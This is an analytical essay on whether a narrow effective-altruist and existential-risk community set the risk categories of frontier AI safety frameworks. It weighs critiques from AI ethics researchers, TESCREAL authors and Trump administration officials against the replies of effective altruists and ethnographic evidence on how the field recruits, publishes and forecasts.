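# Did a Narrow Community Set the Frontier AI Safety Agenda?

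## What the critique claims and what would show it to be true

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many of the companies that build these models publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties specified dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Such a framework requires a developer to add protections or hold a new model back if tests suggest it could help a novice make a pathogen, but usually doesn't apply if the model misjudges job applicants by race. Critics attribute this difference to the people who drew up the risk categories. They argue that a small, like-minded community, with roots in effective altruism and the study of existential risk, decided that "safety" covers extinction, help to weapon-makers and AI autonomy, but not discrimination, surveillance and other everyday harms.

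The difference is easy to confirm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and found that those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered threats including biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and automated AI research. A later edition counted twelve companies with published policies. The main categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cover only risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and only if nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021. A biased hiring model would probably fail both tests, the second because employers discriminated long before 2021. OpenAI adds that its other safeguards deal with many lesser harms, so a harm missing from the framework may still get attention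 elsewhere in the company. Cohere (2025), which sells models to businesses, may be an exception to the pattern, since it built its framework around risks that are "known, measured, or observable".

### The ideas and fields in dispute

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2009, that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It first focused on charitable giving. The law professor Kevin Frazier describes its later turn toward threats to humanity's survival in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), though many effective altruists still work on global poverty or animal welfare. Much of the reasoning for that turn came from longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Future people could vastly outnumber the living, so on this view even slightly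 reducing the chance of losing the future can outweigh large benefits today. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. People who aren't longtermists can also worry about extinction, since it would kill everyone now alive.

The frameworks focus mainly on two kinds of danger, misuse uplift and autonomy risk. Misuse uplift is the extra help an AI model gives someone trying to cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI system acts, copies itself or improves itself outside human control. Everyday harms, by contrast, come from the ordinary use of AI and include discrimination, surveillance, privacy loss, misinformation and psychological harm.

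AI ethics is the field that studies how AI systems, often ones already in use, harm people and groups. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace it to work on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. They think it is misleading to describe AI ethics and AI safety as two hostile camps, because people in both distrust AI companies and want regulation, and many researchers fit neither description. They also argue against the labels "near term" and "long term", because bias will last for decades and a loss of control could do damage within a decade. In their view, the two sides differ mainly in how likely they think uncontrollable AI is, and in whether they are most concerned for the greatest number of people, including future generations, or for those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

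In ordinary English, a harm of either kind would be a matter of safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a simple conception on which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field, including an audit of hiring software. They argue that this conception clashes with the way researchers and organisations in AI safety think and talk. Official texts also disagree about what safety covers. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares two of them. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination and bias as part of safety, while SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, concentrated on mass casualties and great financial loss. A model could satisfy either text and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for something loose enough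 that groups with different aims can cooperate around it without agreeing on what it means. If that is right, no group has sole claim to the word, and the critics' complaint is better framed as a claim about whose meaning reached the documents that developers and legislators act on.

### Epistemic communities and epistemic cultures

Scholars who study the people behind AI safety often call them an epistemic community. The standard definition comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, who wanted to explain why governments facing technical problems sometimes converge on the same policy. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined such a community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge there. The members may come from different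 disciplines, but they share four things:

- values and principles that give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their domain, and so about which policies would help;
- notions of validity, that is, criteria set inside the group for weighing and testing knowledge;
- a common policy enterprise, a set of practices directed at a set of problems in the belief that human welfare will gain.

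A narrow AI safety community might share a conviction that humanity's survival comes before most other goals, a theory of how a capable system could escape control, trust in forecasts and capability tests, and a programme of safety frameworks.

Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from similar groups. Economists as a whole form a profession, because they share methods but not political values, while Keynesians might form an epistemic community. Interest groups and social movements have common values but lack agreed causal beliefs and an agreed body of knowledge. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. It is not obvious where AI safety belongs in this scheme, since outsiders dispute much of what its members take as known. But outside dispute alone does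 not disqualify it as an epistemic community, because Haas's tests of validity are internal to the group. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to AI safety but defines it more loosely, as shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, which a group could meet without having any policy aim.

In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared laboratories in high-energy physics and molecular biology to find out how each field comes to know what it knows. An epistemic culture is the set of arrangements and mechanisms through which a field produces knowledge, shaped by affinity, necessity and historical accident. Two physicists can belong to the same culture and want opposite policies. This matters for the critique because a culture can influence what people notice as a risk even when nobody in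 it is campaigning for anything.

Neither term is an insult. A standard example of an epistemic community is the network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who pressed for limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial chemicals that destroy stratospheric ozone. Haas's study *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) describes how they gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped write the policies. Their methods ranged from persuading individuals to the "capture" of decision-making channels, and they won over both the United States and DuPont, the largest producer. Critics of AI safety describe similar conduct as a scandal, but few people object to it in the ozone case, because the chemistry was right. Haas said explicitly that the theory is about a community's political influence, not whether its advice is correct.

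Even in this case, the cause is disputed. Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, found two popular explanations of the 1987 treaty that restricted these chemicals inadequate: a chemical firm's pursuit of oligopoly profits, and the consensus of an epistemic community. If scholars cannot agree on who brought about the best-known success of this kind, they are unlikely to settle the question quickly for frontier AI.

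### Five claims

The critique contains five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. A community with shared beliefs about AI risk exists.
2. That community is narrow.
3. It shaped the risk categories that developers and governments use.
4. Everyday harms were left out as a result.
5. This history discredits the categories.

A community can exist without being narrow. Frazier argues that this one is real, though it has no formal membership or fixed boundary, and that its members come from many countries and disciplines and have quite different financial stakes in AI. Much of that breadth comes from Frazier's broad definition of the community, which includes people who voice similar doubts but never called themselves members. Bristow and colleagues report that AI ethics researchers complain of a cloistered group made up largely of highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds.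 Both descriptions could be accurate if they refer to different sets of people. Anyone measuring narrowness must first define who belongs to the community and whether "narrow" refers to members' backgrounds or their opinions.

Narrow groups usually fail to change anything. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed, but in Frazier's judgement the letter did nothing to slow the technology. That failure is weak evidence about whether a narrow group could have set the risk categories, because stopping an industry is far harder than supplying its vocabulary. Experts have redrawn categories before. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) describes how governments did not speak of services as part of trade until a community of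 specialists persuaded them to bring services into the world trade rules. Cross also suggests that internal cohesion makes such a community more persuasive. If so, the like-mindedness that critics object to may partly explain the AI safety community's success.

Even if the community wrote extinction and misuse into the frameworks, it may not be the reason they omit everyday harms such as discrimination. Hiring bias already had its own laws and company teams. Testing before release may also work better for weapons uplift, which depends on what a model can do, than for bias, which often appears only once an employer uses the model. Or companies might prefer not to make binding commitments about harms their products already cause.

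The critique's last step, discrediting the agenda because of who set it, is the most tempting and the weakest. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen depends on the model and on biology, not on who first asked. The agenda's origin matters more for other questions, because a homogeneous group may overlook dangers its members never face and has no special authority to rank dangers for everyone else.

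### The strong and the weak version

Critics also differ, often without saying so, over how much influence they allege. The strong version of the critique is that the community decided the agenda, and that the frameworks would contain different categories without it. The weak version is that the community had more influence than its size or representativeness warrants. Cross's work supports treating influence as a matter of degree, since epistemic communities can be strong or weak and do not "simply exist or not exist".

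One good counterexample would refute the strong version. If national security officials would have put biological weapons on the list anyway, the community did not decide that entry. The weak version would survive that finding, but it needs a standard for what "warrants" means. Atmospheric chemists had influence far out of proportion to their numbers, as experts normally do, and rightly so, because they knew the chemistry. So the weak version has force mainly where the community settled questions that expertise cannot settle. Specialists can judge how much a model helps with a toxin, but whether a small chance of extinction should come before discrimination that is certain to occur is a question about values, and a small, unrepresentative group has no better claim to decide it than anyone else.

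### What would show influence

Haas called the research method "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the community's members and their beliefs, traces what they did, shows how it affected decision-makers at several points in time, finds the credible alternatives that it closed off, and examines rival explanations. Applying this method to the AI risk categories gives four tests, although Haas does not set them out in this form.

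For the critique to be true, members of the community must have written the first texts. Evidence of membership must come from outside those texts, such as from funding, employment or a person's own statements. Otherwise the argument is circular, because anyone who writes about AI autonomy would count as a member for doing so.

Later texts must draw on those early ones, through citations, borrowed wording or open acknowledgement. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI acknowledges that its approach draws on METR's proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies, under which developers strengthen safeguards as their models become more capable. But a text can draw on several sources. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI credits a framework from Meta with helping to inform its criteria for choosing risks, and few people would place Meta inside the community.

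For the critique to be true, outsiders must not have reached the same categories on their own. Fear of machines escaping control is far older than effective altruism. Wang quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning in 1960 of a coming "dominance of the machine". The community therefore did not originate the idea, but it may still have carried it from essays into company policy. Haas advised comparing countries and organisations where a community was active with those where it was not, and looking at the periods before and after. For AI, that would mean finding developers or governments with few ties to effective altruism and checking which categories they list.

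Finally, those with the power to refuse the categories must have accepted them for the community's reasons, which is the hardest of the four conditions to establish. As Haas observed, leaders sometimes consult experts to justify what they already intend to do, and can blame them later if it goes badly. A developer might adopt the language of catastrophe because it makes the product sound powerful, or because the law requires it. OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Mixed motives do not rule out influence, since Haas found that advisers consulted for political reasons may still steer policy toward their own goals.

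Circumstances can make influence more or less likely without proving it. The studies that Cross reviewed suggest that experts persuade best when an issue is new and uncertain, when they have access to the people in charge, when they enter early enough to set the terms of debate, and when rival networks are less cohesive. Frontier AI in 2023 was new and uncertain, but it lacked another favourable condition, respected quantitative data, because estimates of the chance of extinction rested largely on judgement. Cross also reports a standing objection to this literature, that it takes experts' access to power for granted and overlooks competitors who may have been more convincing. In AI, those competitors include the companies themselves, which could have declined to publish any framework.

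## The critics' arguments, from AI ethics researchers to the Trump administration

In December 2022 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who studies algorithmic bias, accused effective altruists of steering AI research in the name of safety. In September 2026 officials in the Trump administration made much the same accusation. Gebru wanted AI companies to answer for harms their products already cause, whereas the officials wanted to spare those companies regulation. Other critics object to the AI safety field's methods, its funding or its confidence in its own reasoning. These criticisms rest on different premises, so a finding that refutes one may not refute the others.

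### A small group and a technical agenda

Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, described EA as an overwhelmingly white and male group, based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley. She argued that its ideology now drove AI research and had created a race to spread harmful systems. In a public conversation the next year, which appears in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said that a decade earlier many AI researchers had laughed at talk of machines destroying humanity, and she could avoid the people who took it seriously. Then, she said, effective altruists, the people who most feared advanced AI, put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies developing it, such as Anthropic, and she could no longer avoid them.

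Lazar and Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?*, made a more limited case in the journal *Science* in July 2023. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson is a sociologist and former White House science adviser. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Major AI companies are reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harms from current systems.
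2. Governments are turning to the same young field for answers. Britain had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning an international summit.
3. The field's prevailing agenda is technical, and technical work cannot answer the critical questions about AI.
4. Therefore only a sociotechnical approach, one that studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, can limit AI's current and potential dangers.

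A hiring model illustrates the third premise. Engineers can measure whether it scores two groups of applicants differently, but whether it discriminates in practice also depends on how an employer uses the scores and whether a rejected applicant can appeal. Lazar and Nelson's argument doesn't depend on the community being small. They object to the technical agenda's methods, so they could still call it inadequate if thousands of engineers from every background had drawn it up. They also want the same approach for present and future harms, rather than setting one against the other.

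The first premise supports less than it may seem. A company can cut one team and expand another without moving money between them, and technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time. The word "only" in the conclusion is also too strong, because training a model to refuse to help with a toxin is technical work that can reduce a danger, even if it leaves many others.

Neither article fully explains why future harms should take priority over current ones. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the civil-society organisation AlgorithmWatch, describes reasoning that would lead to this priority. Proponents hold that humanity's subjugation by a superintelligent system would dwarf every other problem, and that society must prevent it in advance because nobody could defeat such a system once it acted. Someone who accepts only the first claim could still deal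 with discrimination today and superintelligence later, but accepting both means starting on superintelligence now. AlgorithmWatch sees that priority in how companies, governments and philanthropists spend their money.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, then asked why anyone wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or exceed people at almost any intellectual task. Their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* names seven ideologies, which it groups under the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to bring an abrupt break in history, and modern cosmists hope that humans will merge with machines and spread through the universe.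 Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better. The other two ideologies are effective altruism and longtermism.

Torres told the Truthdig audience that the acronym began as a way to save space. When they mentioned Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who wrote early papers on existential risk, they had to add that he was a transhumanist who had joined the Extropians in the 1990s, worked closely with the leading cosmist and helped to found longtermism. His institute also shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Many other people named in the paper needed similarly long descriptions.

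Gebru and Torres's paper contains two claims that readers often treat as one. One is that the pursuit of AGI has its roots in eugenics. Eugenics was the attempt to improve the human stock, first by controlling who had children. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they distinguish this first wave from a second, which began when genetic engineering seemed to make improvement possible within one generation. They argue that first-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism, that the other six TESCREAL ideologies grew out of it or share its members, and that these ideologies drive the pursuit of AGI.

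The organisation Globaia lists much of the evidence in its digest of the paper. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 1996 leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence on the movement's mailing list. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones. This is good evidence about transhumanism, and Torres says it is uncontroversial to classify transhumanism as "liberal" eugenics, which leaves the choice to individuals. The evidence is weaker for effective altruism, which began with charitable giving and which Gebru and Torres connect to the other movements mainly through shared members.

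Their other claim is about the present. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, an introduction to the paper from Gebru's research institute, states that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. It adds that the movement uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. With the details that Jaiswal gives, the argument about safety is as follows:

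1. Companies in pursuit of AGI build systems without a defined purpose.
2. Nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so these systems are unsafe.
3. Their faulty outputs and environmental costs already fall most heavily on marginalised groups.
4. By presenting AGI as a question of human survival, the companies can call themselves "AI safety" organisations while they escape responsibility for those harms.

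None of these four statements depends on the history involving Julian Huxley. Companies could hide behind talk of extinction even if transhumanism had no link to eugenics. The history could also be exactly as Gebru and Torres describe even if today's engineers know nothing about it. Their paper allows for this by accepting that not everyone who works towards AGI holds these views.

A developer might dispute the second statement by arguing that a frontier safety framework only has to cover the few uses of a model that could kill thousands of people, and that engineers can design tests for those. But a developer who argues this concedes that the remaining uses may go untested, which is much of what Gebru and Torres complain about. The fourth statement is harder to prove, because "evade" implies intent. A critic would need internal documents or testimony to show that executives talk about extinction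 to avoid questions about bias. The weaker claim that such talk draws attention away from bias, whatever its purpose, requires evidence only about what legislators and journalists focus on.

Gebru and Torres offer evidence about present attitudes inside EA. Globaia's digest describes PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value"), a score that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for rating people. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that people lost points for a normal IQ of 100, scored low if they worked on poverty or climate change, and scored highest if they worked on AI. If her account is correct, some staff in a central EA organisation ranked people by cause and by intelligence. This is not direct evidence of how AI companies chose their risk categories.

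### Objections to the bundle

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan accepts that the label has a use. People in Silicon Valley who disagree about nearly everything may still take for granted that human minds aren't unique and that AI will help determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who agree on voting, free criticism of rulers and equal laws but rarely mention it. But Brennan argues that Torres mistakes these shared premises for shared beliefs. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

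Brennan also argues that longtermists put AI ahead of climate change because they think it more likely to cause extinction, so the real dispute is about facts and the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". Brennan's own example suggests otherwise. Toby Ord, one of EA's founders, put the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan thinks this estimate should make most people care slightly more about the climate, but should make a longtermist seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Both start from the same probability, so the difference must come from how much each values future people. Facts may settle the matter for someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years, but the philosophy makes a large difference for someone who thinks this very unlikely.

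Lazar rejects the label too, though he shares many of Gebru's concerns. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), he calls it "highly polemical" and says it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. He blames the lack of serious scholarly engagement with it on Gebru and Torres, who in his view attack anyone who disagrees with them on social media. Torres replies that the concept is new and increasingly popular, and that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". The case Lazar made with Nelson doesn't depend on the seven ideologies.

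Another problem with using the bundle to explain the safety agenda is that Gebru and Torres include both accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky, who want to stop it. Torres told Religion News Service that this is a family quarrel between people who want the same future in space but disagree about the timing and the danger. Brennan described parties at which about half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. Both accounts may be accurate, but shared intellectual origins can't explain why only one side wants safety frameworks. The doomers differ from the accelerationists in their higher estimate of the danger, so the source of that estimate matters more to the history of the risk categories than the ideas they share with Andreessen.

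### The campaign of September 2026

The accusation reached the US government after several heads of AI companies called for slower development. On 14 September 2026 President Trump told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that fear of an AI takeover was a hoax. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and used to be his AI czar, placed EA-linked organisations in what he calls a "Doomer Industrial Complex". By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) had described an effort to cast effective altruists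 as the enemy.

The officials never set out their case in one place, but it can be pieced together from their statements. They say that effective altruists, whose ideology is alien to most Americans, fund and promote the AI safety movement. In the officials' view, the catastrophe effective altruists fear will not happen, and the regulation effective altruists want would let China overtake the United States, so the country should reject their agenda. The case depends mostly on the claim that the catastrophe will not happen, because a warning can be right even if the people who first gave it seem strange.

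The following week, a memo about EA began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, obtained the text and report that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, calls it a "White House memo", which is accurate only in that people read it there.

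The author wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the people who built the EA network. It also names his sister Daniela, the company's president, whose husband, Holden Karnofsky, once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety. The author called these connections "the Anthropic knot". The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but Curi and Caputo note that it doesn't directly connect Amodei with these topics. He denies being an effective altruist, and his sister has said "I don't identify with that terminology".

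Hostility to EA extends beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that EA's beliefs were crazy and dangerous. But the administration had its own reasons to target EA. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, argue that opponents of regulation attack EA to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. They cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Most of those people cannot be effective altruists. The poll doesn't show where they got the idea, but politicians don't address their fear by attacking EA.

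### Too close to the companies, too sure of the model

Some critics take the danger of AI seriously but distrust the people who claim to be dealing with it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should therefore take the lead instead. The article appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, observed that the IPO had made millionaires and billionaires of employees who are effective altruists or sympathetic to them. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, had predicted in September that billions of dollars would flow from the IPO to effective altruism.

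If that prediction is correct, the movement's income will depend partly on the share price of a company that strict regulation could hurt. That would be a conflict of interest, but it wouldn't prove bad conduct. To show that EA organisations can't restrain the industry, critics would need cases in which those organisations softened or dropped a demand that threatened companies their donors own shares in.

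The blogger Venkatesh Rao (2026) argues in *EA Safety* that the trouble lies in how effective altruists reason. He describes an "EA formation", a network spanning philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety, AI governance and parts of the AI industry. He has friends in it and doesn't think its aims are malign. But he argues that its members combine very abstract moral reasoning with a strong urge to act on the results, and that they are good at expressing uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. He thinks a forecaster in this network will readily lower an estimated chance of catastrophe from 80% to 60%, but is less likely to ask what counts as value, which kinds of evidence the calculation excludes, or who is entitled to set priorities for everyone else. Rao concludes that the network's power needs checks and balances because its members now substantially influence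 how others think about AI.

This comes close to describing an epistemic culture in Knorr Cetina's sense, and it would explain why a framework might favour harms that are easy to count. OpenAI's numerical threshold for deaths and damage fits that explanation, but a company's lawyers might also prefer a number to a vague standard. Rao's evidence is mostly twenty years of acquaintance, and his definition is very loose. It counts as a member anyone "formed" by a certain set of ideas and methods, so the claim that members wrote the risk categories could easily become circular.

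### Where the critics agree and where they conflict

Torres and Trump's adviser probably agree on little else, but in September 2026 they gave nearly the same account of Anthropic. Torres called it "basically an EA organization" and placed Dario Amodei "among the very first EAs". Within a week, Curi and Caputo reported that the adviser's memo put him at the foundation of the movement. Torres calls EA a cult, and the adviser wanted readers to see it as cultish. Both also accuse effective altruists of caring more about hypothetical future people than about the living. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent investigations would be, because both could draw on the same public record of interviews, marriages and donations. Anthropic's leaders dispute the label more than the connections. Scribner notes that *Time* magazine found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders,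 although neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist.

The critics disagree about what the safety agenda does to the industry. Gebru and Torres argue that it protects companies from accountability. In October 2026, Gyauch-Lewis added in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Sacks argues that EA-linked organisations want rules that would handicap American companies. Gebru and Torres can't be right about the overall effect if Sacks is, since the agenda leaves AI companies either freer or less free than they would otherwise be.

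More limited versions of the two claims are compatible. A developer might accept duties concerning biological weapons and, partly as a result, face less pressure over bias or the treatment of workers. The agenda might also help some companies and hurt others. According to Curi and Caputo, the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft were trying to spread a more positive message about AI, while Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk joined Amodei in calling for slower development. Both sides would have difficulty explaining this division. Nvidia would have little reason to resist fear of catastrophe if it protected the whole industry, and company leaders would be unlikely to encourage that fear if it only held their companies back, unless they expected new rules to hurt their rivals more.

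The critics also disagree with one another about the danger. Trump calls it a hoax. Torres expects any serious attempt to achieve the TESCREAL future to end in human extinction. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent, which is closer to Yudkowsky's position on policy than to Sacks's. Convincing evidence that AI systems can escape human control would ruin the administration's case and strengthen Williams's. It would hardly affect the argument of Lazar and Nelson, who already accept that advanced AI has potential dangers and object to the methods for limiting them.

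All these critics except Lazar and Nelson rely on the claim that an influential community exists. Only the AI ethics critics also claim that its influence drew attention away from everyday harms. The administration's officials do not complain that companies neglect discrimination or surveillance, and Williams's objection concerns who should restrain the AI industry, not which harms it overlooks. The 2026 campaign made the accusation against EA far better known but added no evidence that the community's influence drew attention away from everyday harms.

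### What effective altruists reply

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that EA's ideas are strange enough that people can sincerely misinterpret them. He accepted that EA now emphasises AI safety more than any other cause, but said it would be false to equate the two, because global health and development have received much more money for many years. That is a fair answer to people who describe EA as a doomsday cult, but it doesn't address the charge that EA influenced the AI safety agenda. A movement could spend most of its money on malaria nets and still have supplied the AI industry's risk categories, because writing a policy costs far less than running a health programme.

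Others in the same report stressed the movement's loose organisation. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the giving platform Giving What We Can, welcomed EA's lack of a leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit, said that its members share values rather than an identity. This loose organisation makes a coordinated plot less likely, but an epistemic community in Haas's sense does not need a leader.

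One EA supporter came close to endorsing the critics' account. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at an EA conference in New York, told AFP that without EA's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". Brandes meant this as praise, but his claim is as sweeping as anything Gebru has written about EA's influence. It is one admirer's opinion, and Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning is a reason to doubt it.

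People within the EA movement also argue about Robinson's distinction between EA and AI safety. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on an EA forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Its author has the impression that for many of the most prominent organisations and individuals, making AGI go well is in practice all that matters. This is compatible with Robinson's point about money, because donations can keep going to global health while leaders focus elsewhere. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo for a meeting of EA organisers, proposes instead that the movement look beyond traditional AI safety, to the welfare of AI systems, the concentration of human power, and the use of AI to persuade people and disrupt public knowledge.

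## Ethnography and insiders' accounts of how the community works

Most of the critics assume that an influential AI safety community exists. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in *First Monday* in 2024 by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, provides the fullest evidence that it does. They asked which social, intellectual and organisational practices built the community and sustain it. They begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online forums about the future of AI. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. Each step is a reasonable choice, but by the end one community has supplied the student's friends, reading, career and research questions.

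Like Knorr Cetina's work on laboratories, the study describes how a group comes to know things rather than counting its members. It covers four sites: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions. The researchers argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, and that this has merged several groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk into one.

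Ahmed explained the study's origin in a podcast, which Hendrix (2024) published as a transcript in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed noticed a tight cluster of people with these interests at AI events. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began funding them through the Future Fund, part of the charitable arm of his exchange FTX. Ahmed wanted to see what a small community would do with so much money.

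The researchers are not neutral. Ahmed told Hendrix that the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety was leading policymakers away from problems they could solve. The journal issue also contained Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL paper, and its editors had gathered work about power in AI that was hard to get published. The contributors reviewed one another's papers, so anyone who discounts AI safety research because friends check it has the same reason to discount this study. However, much of what the study describes matches what members of the community say about themselves.

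A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose not to examine AI ethics or other parallel communities in depth. AI ethics has its own conferences and mentors, and students in most fields learn from senior colleagues which questions matter. Without a comparison, the study can't distinguish the practices that make AI safety unusually closed from those common to any young field.

### Careers and forums

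The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, is open about recruiting. According to its *AI safety fieldbuilding*, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. The organisation attributes some of this growth to public interest but much of it to deliberate recruitment and training. It also calls dedication to the cause "critical" in a recruiter, since committed people find it easier to inspire others. That advice is sensible for a movement but riskier for a research field, because a newcomer who doubts the danger may be the person most likely to find a mistake.

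Some effective altruists share this worry. The essay *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA* criticizes how career advisers "shuttle" newcomers into causes the movement has already chosen, including AI safety, and recommends that most newcomers keep their existing plans.

However, not everyone who enters this way adopts the community's beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix about computer science professors who used Future Fund money to take a term off teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. Others wore EA merchandise but said they liked the community more than its ideas. The community can therefore spread its questions through people who don't share its beliefs, but counting them all as members would overstate how much they agree.

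Whose contributions the community notices depends on its forums. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay in Transformer, a publication about AI, describes how they work. Many alignment researchers, who try to make AI act according to human values, first publish on LessWrong. To join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, people must have earned "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong; working on alignment professionally is not enough. Personal connections also help people get jobs. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting a team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet".

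The essay is partly an insider's account, since Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that funds much of AI safety and has close ties to effective altruism. The essay's criticism therefore carries some extra weight, because the publication had little to gain by offending its funder.

### How forecasts become assumptions

Forecasting replaces the question of whether AI threatens humanity with questions about when and how likely. Anyone debating whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 50% has already accepted that it makes sense to estimate it. Eric Drexler, a technologist who has long written about advanced AI, thinks the field went wrong before it reached the estimates. He argues that AI safety researchers assume, almost as dogma, that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal struggling to survive, although AI has no such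 evolutionary history. In his view, they have mistaken possibilities for inevitabilities. If he is right, even a careful forecast of when such a system will arrive could be wrong about the kind of system to expect.

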